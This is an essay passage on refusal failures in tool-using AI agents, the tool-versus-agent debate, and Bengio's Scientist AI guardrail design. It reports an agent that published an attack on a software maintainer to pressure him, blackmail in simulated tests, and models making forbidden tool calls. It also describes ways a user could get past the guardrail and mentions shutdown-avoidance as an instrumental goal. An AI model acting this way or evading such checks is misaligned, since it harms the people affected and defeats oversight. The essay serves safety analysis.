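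These figures are not a ranking of the models, because the researchers were looking for failures and refined some scenarios by testing them on particular models. The cases are also simulations, but Lynch and colleagues mention a real incident. An autonomous agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a software library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision.

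### Malfunction or the wrong conditions?

When a model refuses a request in chat but carries it out with tools, its tendency to refuse may have malfunctioned, like a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire, or it may be in conditions for which training never selected it, like a smoke alarm under water.

Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, draws this distinction for living things. A trait is dysfunctional only if it fails because of something inside the organism, not because the environment is unsuitable. A blindfolded person cannot see, but nothing is wrong with their eyes. Garson's main example is *Daphnia*, a tiny crustacean that grows a helmet-shaped head if it develops near predators. If the predators disappear, the helmet only slows the animal down and uses energy. Garson considers this bad luck rather than dysfunction, since nothing went wrong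 in the animal's development.

By that standard, most of the failures in the matched-request study are not malfunctions. Of Qwen's roughly 209 unsafe calls, about 150 came from requests it had refused in chat, so its refusals still worked there. The other 59 or so are more plausibly malfunctions, because Qwen had also failed to refuse those requests in chat, but its training may never have covered requests of that kind.

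Whether something counts as dysfunctional also depends on how we describe its function. A heart beats, and by beating it circulates blood, which keeps the animal alive. If an artery in the brain bursts, the heart may go on beating while blood fails to circulate properly. Garson follows Karen Neander in holding that an organ is dysfunctional only if it cannot perform its most immediate function, which for the heart is beating. One practical reason is that calling something dysfunctional marks it for repair, and in this case a surgeon should repair the artery, not the heart.

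The immediate function of refusal training is to produce refusals, and its more distant function is to prevent harm. When GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call and then wrote a refusal, the training fulfilled only the immediate function. Training the model to write better refusals would target the part that already worked. The developer needs to change what the model does before the call, or block the call in the scaffold.

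*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) distinguishes several ways in which a changed environment can stop a trait from doing what it was selected for. Two of them fit refusals well. In the first, the trait develops normally but has become ineffective. Pale peppered moths were well hidden on lichen-covered trees until pollution killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark. An agent's written refusal to make a payment is similarly ineffective if the payment has already gone through.

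In the other case, the new environment causes the organism to misrepresent its situation. A model might likewise fail to recognize that a request is harmful when it arrives as an instruction to call a function. The weaker refusal signal in models with tools is consistent with this but does not prove it, because restoring the signal usually failed to make the calls safe. If this is the problem, the remedy is to include harmful requests of this form in training.

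Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, judges whether an artifact has malfunctioned by what its designers intended. A failure counts as a malfunction only if a competent operator was trying to use the artifact for its intended function, in conditions for which it was designed. A car that won't start because it has no petrol has not malfunctioned. But a bad design can cause malfunctions, as in the Ford Pinto, whose petrol tank exploded on impact.

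Baker's account gives a different answer for a model that a company sells as an agent. The company designed that model to work under conditions that include using tools, so failing to refuse is a malfunction even if safety training never included a tool. A selected-effect theorist who looks only at what training rewarded would say the same failure happened outside the conditions of selection. The theories disagree about Claude 4 because Anthropic offered it for agent work but gave it safety training meant mostly for chat. Baker's answer is more useful for deciding who is responsible, and the selected-effect answer for deciding what to fix.

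The distinction also affects testing. Further tests of the same kind should expose refusals that fail in the conditions for which training selected them. But if refusals fail only outside those conditions, a model could pass every chat test while its tool calls remained unsafe. Testers would then need to use the actual product's tools, scaffold and standing instructions, inspect the tool calls as well as the closing message, and repeat the tests whenever the product gained a tool. On Baker's view, a seller should do this for every use it advertises. Matched requests can show which kind of failure has occurred, but only if their wording stays the same when the tools are added.

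Further training can change the answer. Once a developer rewards a model for refusing to make harmful tool calls, training has selected its refusals partly for preventing those calls. If the model later failed to refuse one, that would be a malfunction on either view.

The chat advice that reduced blackmail is a less straightforward case. The training itself rewarded only good advice, so good conduct in an agent looks like an exaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense. But Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and favoured this one partly because it made agents behave better. That was also a form of selection, so preventing misbehaviour in agents is arguably one of the chosen dataset's functions. It also means that a good score on the test that guided their choice is weaker evidence than a good score on scenarios that played no part in it.

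## Predictors designed not to be agents

OpenAI and Anthropic wanted systems that could do many kinds of work, and prediction was only a means to that end. Some researchers instead want a predictor for its own sake, and propose building powerful AI systems that answer questions and have no goals, because they consider agents too dangerous. The argument from original design is strongest for these systems, since their builders would intend them to be predictors and would choose their training and structure accordingly.

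### Tool AI and the pressure to make it an agent

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky's main example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it doesn't try to bring about any outcome. It shows the driver a route, which the driver can ignore.

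*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent carries out that action, while a tool presents the calculation to a person, along with the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well.

On these definitions, an engineer can turn a tool into an agent by replacing the last step. If a car maker connects a route planner to a self-driving car, the planner does the same calculation as before, but now the car makes the turns. A tool is safer because a person reads its plans. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. Any reader would reject the first. A bad plan would be much harder to spot if it consisted of 50,000 lines of code, most of which did what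 the reader wanted.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* calls such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", a name that draws attention to the planning that tools and agents share. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might even recommend its own conversion into an agent. Suppose it has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than any of the others, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. Despite the title, the tool could recommend this without wanting it, just by answering the question correctly.

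The writer Gwern Branwen makes a broader argument, partly economic and partly technical, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Buyers will tend to prefer agents, because a tool that waits for a person to approve and carry out every action is slower and less valuable than an agent that acts by itself. Gwern also holds that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, because solving them involves choosing what to do next. A system that learns to choose actions can also learn which data to study, how long to think and when to look something up, which should make it better at answering questions too. If so, a system designed not to be an agent will be less intelligent than it could have been.

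The economic argument has held up well, since companies soon turned chat assistants into agents for coding and then for office work. The technical argument is harder to judge. Training on fixed text seems to have supplied much of what reasoning models use, so prediction alone can produce considerable ability. But agents trained over many turns recovered from mistakes better than their base models did, and a system that only answers questions would have few chances to learn that.

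Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. This is a fair objection to a company that trains a model to complete tasks and then calls it a tool, but a weaker one to somebody who proposes a different kind of training.

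### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They think an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. Scientist AI would have a great deal of intelligence, very few affordances and no goals.

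Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to model the world instead of what people write. Like Scientist AI, a base model has no goals by their definition, but a scaffold can still give it a goal in the prompt, as in the ReAct experiments.

The design has two components. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and a theory becomes more probable if it predicts the data well and is short. In symbols, the probability of a theory *T* given data *D* is

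$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

where *ℓ(T)* is the length of the theory in bits. An inference machine then takes a question, *X*, and a possible answer, *Y*, and gives the probability that the answer is true, averaged over all the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally probable, and one implies a 2% chance of serious harm while the other implies 40%. The inference machine should report 21%, the average of the two. An ordinary model might use only the first theory and confidently report 2%. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average over all of them.

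These probabilities are about whether statements are true, whereas a language model's are about which words come next. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on it would learn to repeat them. The data for Scientist AI would record only that a certain source had made each claim. More such claims would teach the system about the people who make them, without necessarily raising the probability it assigns to a flat Earth.

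Several features of the design are meant to prevent goals from developing. Training only adjusts the network to fit a fixed set of data, so it does not reward the system for what happens after somebody reads an answer. Each question has a single correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can also ask it to assume that nobody will see its answer, so that an election forecast, for instance, does not take into account its own influence on voters. Finally, a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to state, and ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any evidence is considered.

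Bengio and colleagues admit that some of these protections are incomplete. A question that assumes something impossible has no single correct answer, so the system would have to reject it. A real network will also approximate the correct probabilities rather than match them exactly. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on hidden agendas.

Scientist AI is also meant to serve as a guardrail on other systems, including agents. When an agent proposes an action, the world model generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and the guardrail blocks the action if the risk is too high. An agent could not then exploit a loophole that exists under only one reading of the rule.

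### What LawZero has published since

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system.

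LawZero's most detailed publication is a formal safety case by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the central component the Predictor and require its training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that training may not reward a version of the model for the effects its predictions would have. This excludes both reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between versions of the model by how well their predictions turned out after release.

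In terms of selected effects, the designers are trying to prevent any selection for steering the world. They have to rule it out in companies as well as in training programs, because a firm that tried several Predictors and kept the one that earned it the most money would be selecting for consequences without changing any weights.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even with its guardrail in place:

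$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

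The proof is short if one assumes that *C*<sub>bad</sub> has a limit. Showing that both numbers are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which few random networks would make, and that training would not reward those errors. Both points are plausible but hard to check. A randomly initialised network almost never predicts well, so nobody can collect a sample of accurate ones and count how many are dangerous.

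The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the Predictor. It sets requirements for labelling the training data but does not supply a finished method. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models, which could often identify the sentence at which researchers had disturbed their activations. The researchers discuss whether a model might use such signs to detect that it is in training. In November 2026 Be Giant described Scientist AI as still being built.

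### How a user could build an agent around it

A user who wanted an agent would not need to retrain the Predictor. An ordinary program could use it as follows:

1. The user writes down a goal, *G*, and the program keeps a record, *c*, of everything that has happened so far.
2. The program lists some possible actions, which an ordinary language model can suggest.
3. For each action, the program asks the Predictor how probable the goal would be if somebody took that action.
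4. The program carries out the action with the highest probability, adds the result to the record and starts again.

If *Q* is the Predictor's estimate, the action at step *t* is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; Q\big(G \mid c_t, \text{do}(a)\big)$$

where do(*a*) means that somebody makes the action happen. PaLM at least wrote the commands in the ReAct loop. Here the Predictor supplies only numbers, and a few lines of code compare them.

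Suppose an online shop uses this program to try to double its sales in a month. The Predictor estimates a 20% chance of success for a price cut, 25% for advertising and 45% for posting fake reviews of a rival. The program posts the fake reviews. The Predictor has no goal and its estimates were honest, but the shop now has an agent that commits fraud.

Bengio and colleagues described this possibility in the 2025 proposal and noted that a user might create such an agent unintentionally. Bengio presented it as an opportunity in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2026. After building the guardrail, LawZero plans to build an agent from the same kind of Predictor. The agent would query the Predictor for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a scaffold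 receives the goal and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts their consequences.

The Predictor's lack of memory does not prevent any of this, because the user's program keeps the record. LawZero therefore relies on other protections against misuse, above all the guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a probability of 55%. Before releasing that figure, the scaffold checks the probability that releasing it would lead to a harm on the designers' list. The estimate is 30%, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

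The formal rule compares the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, *p*<sub>1</sub>, with the probability if it does not, *p*<sub>0</sub>. It withholds the answer when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

where *α* is a threshold that the designers choose. If the toxin had a 1% chance of causing harm without the answer, releasing it would multiply the odds by about 42.

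The same rule could block the shop's question about fake reviews, but only if the designers had counted fraud as a harm and the question made the fraud apparent. A user could also split a harmful plan into harmless-looking questions, although the guardrail can consider earlier questions if the scaffold supplies them. And a program that searches for the best action also searches, in effect, for the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail missed one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors were independent, a program that tried 1,000 harmful actions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor should therefore also estimate how reliable each answer is, so that the system can reject questions whose answers are unreliable. That helps only if these estimates remain accurate for the unusual questions that a search is likely to find.

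Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest that a safe public version might let users ask only for facts and forbid questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. The shop's program could get round both restrictions by asking whether a price cut would double sales. This question has the same form as one of the researchers' own examples of a useful question, whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions. Blocking all questions of this form would make the system useless for planning, so the filter has to assess each one by its likely effects.

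All these protections work only if the user has to go through LawZero's scaffold. Someone with a copy of the Predictor could leave out the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and call for security, regulation and international treaties.

### Purpose, structure and control

A designer who wants a system to remain a predictor can state its purpose, build it without some capacity, or control who may use and alter it. Some of these measures work better than others when a new user has different aims.

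A statement of purpose has the least effect. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says the organisation exists to put safety before commercial imperatives. Donors and staff can hold LawZero to this, but a stranger with a copy of the Predictor has made no such commitment. Function essentialists could still call the copy a predictor, but it would answer the stranger's questions whatever its proper function was.

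Structure survives better, because the stranger's copy would still have no memory and no means of acting. If the training worked, it would also have no goals of its own. The protection this gives depends on how hard the missing parts are to supply. A short program can provide a memory and carry out actions, and the user can type in a goal. Knowledge is much harder to add. A model that has never learned any chemistry will be little help to a poisoner, whatever software surrounds it, until somebody trains it further. Bengio and colleagues mention such narrow systems as another way to limit risk, but Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent, so it would already have the part of agency that is hardest to add and lack only goals and the means to act, which a user can easily supply.

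A user who has the weights can also change the structure. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio warns that anyone with an openly released model can delete the lines of code that contain its safety conditions, or fine-tune away its safety training. Someone who stole a Predictor could do the same.

Restricting access works against users whatever their aims, because it does not depend on their cooperation. But it lasts only as long as somebody maintains it, and a theft, a leak or a new owner could end it. A company can restrict access to an agent in the same way, so this protection has little to do with the system being a predictor. It also does not restrain the organisation that controls access. LawZero intends to make an agent from its own Predictor, so its designers may be the first to repurpose it.

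### Why a predictor may still be safer

An AI model can misbehave when nobody asks it to, as Anthropic's blackmail tests showed. Better training data made such misbehavior much rarer, so design can evidently shape a system's dispositions. If LawZero trained a Predictor without goals, that would remove one source of harm for most users, who are not trying to make the system dangerous.

Some of that benefit would carry over to agents that other people built around the Predictor. The shop's agent would have the shop's goal and no hidden one, and an auditor could read that goal in the program instead of having to find it in billions of weights. If the owner thought to ask whether the plan involved fraud, the Predictor should answer honestly, whereas a system whose own goal was for the plan to succeed might not.

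A user's careless goal can still do great damage. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking even a goalless system for plans could bring back the problem of instrumental goals, which are steps such as gaining money or avoiding shutdown that help with almost any aim. A plan that includes such steps may be the most likely to succeed, and a program that selects plans by their chance of success will then choose it. The Predictor's lack of goals therefore protects people from a system pursuing its own aims, but much less from the consequences of a user's instructions.

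The guardrail is the most promising use because it needs only predictions. A company that installs a guardrail has no reason to turn it into an agent and can sell it alongside its agents, without competing with them, so Gwern's economic argument is weaker here. But Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, and LawZero has far less money than the companies that build the most capable agents. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. Such a model has learned from human writing and may have acquired the drives that Bengio wants to keep out of Scientist AI.
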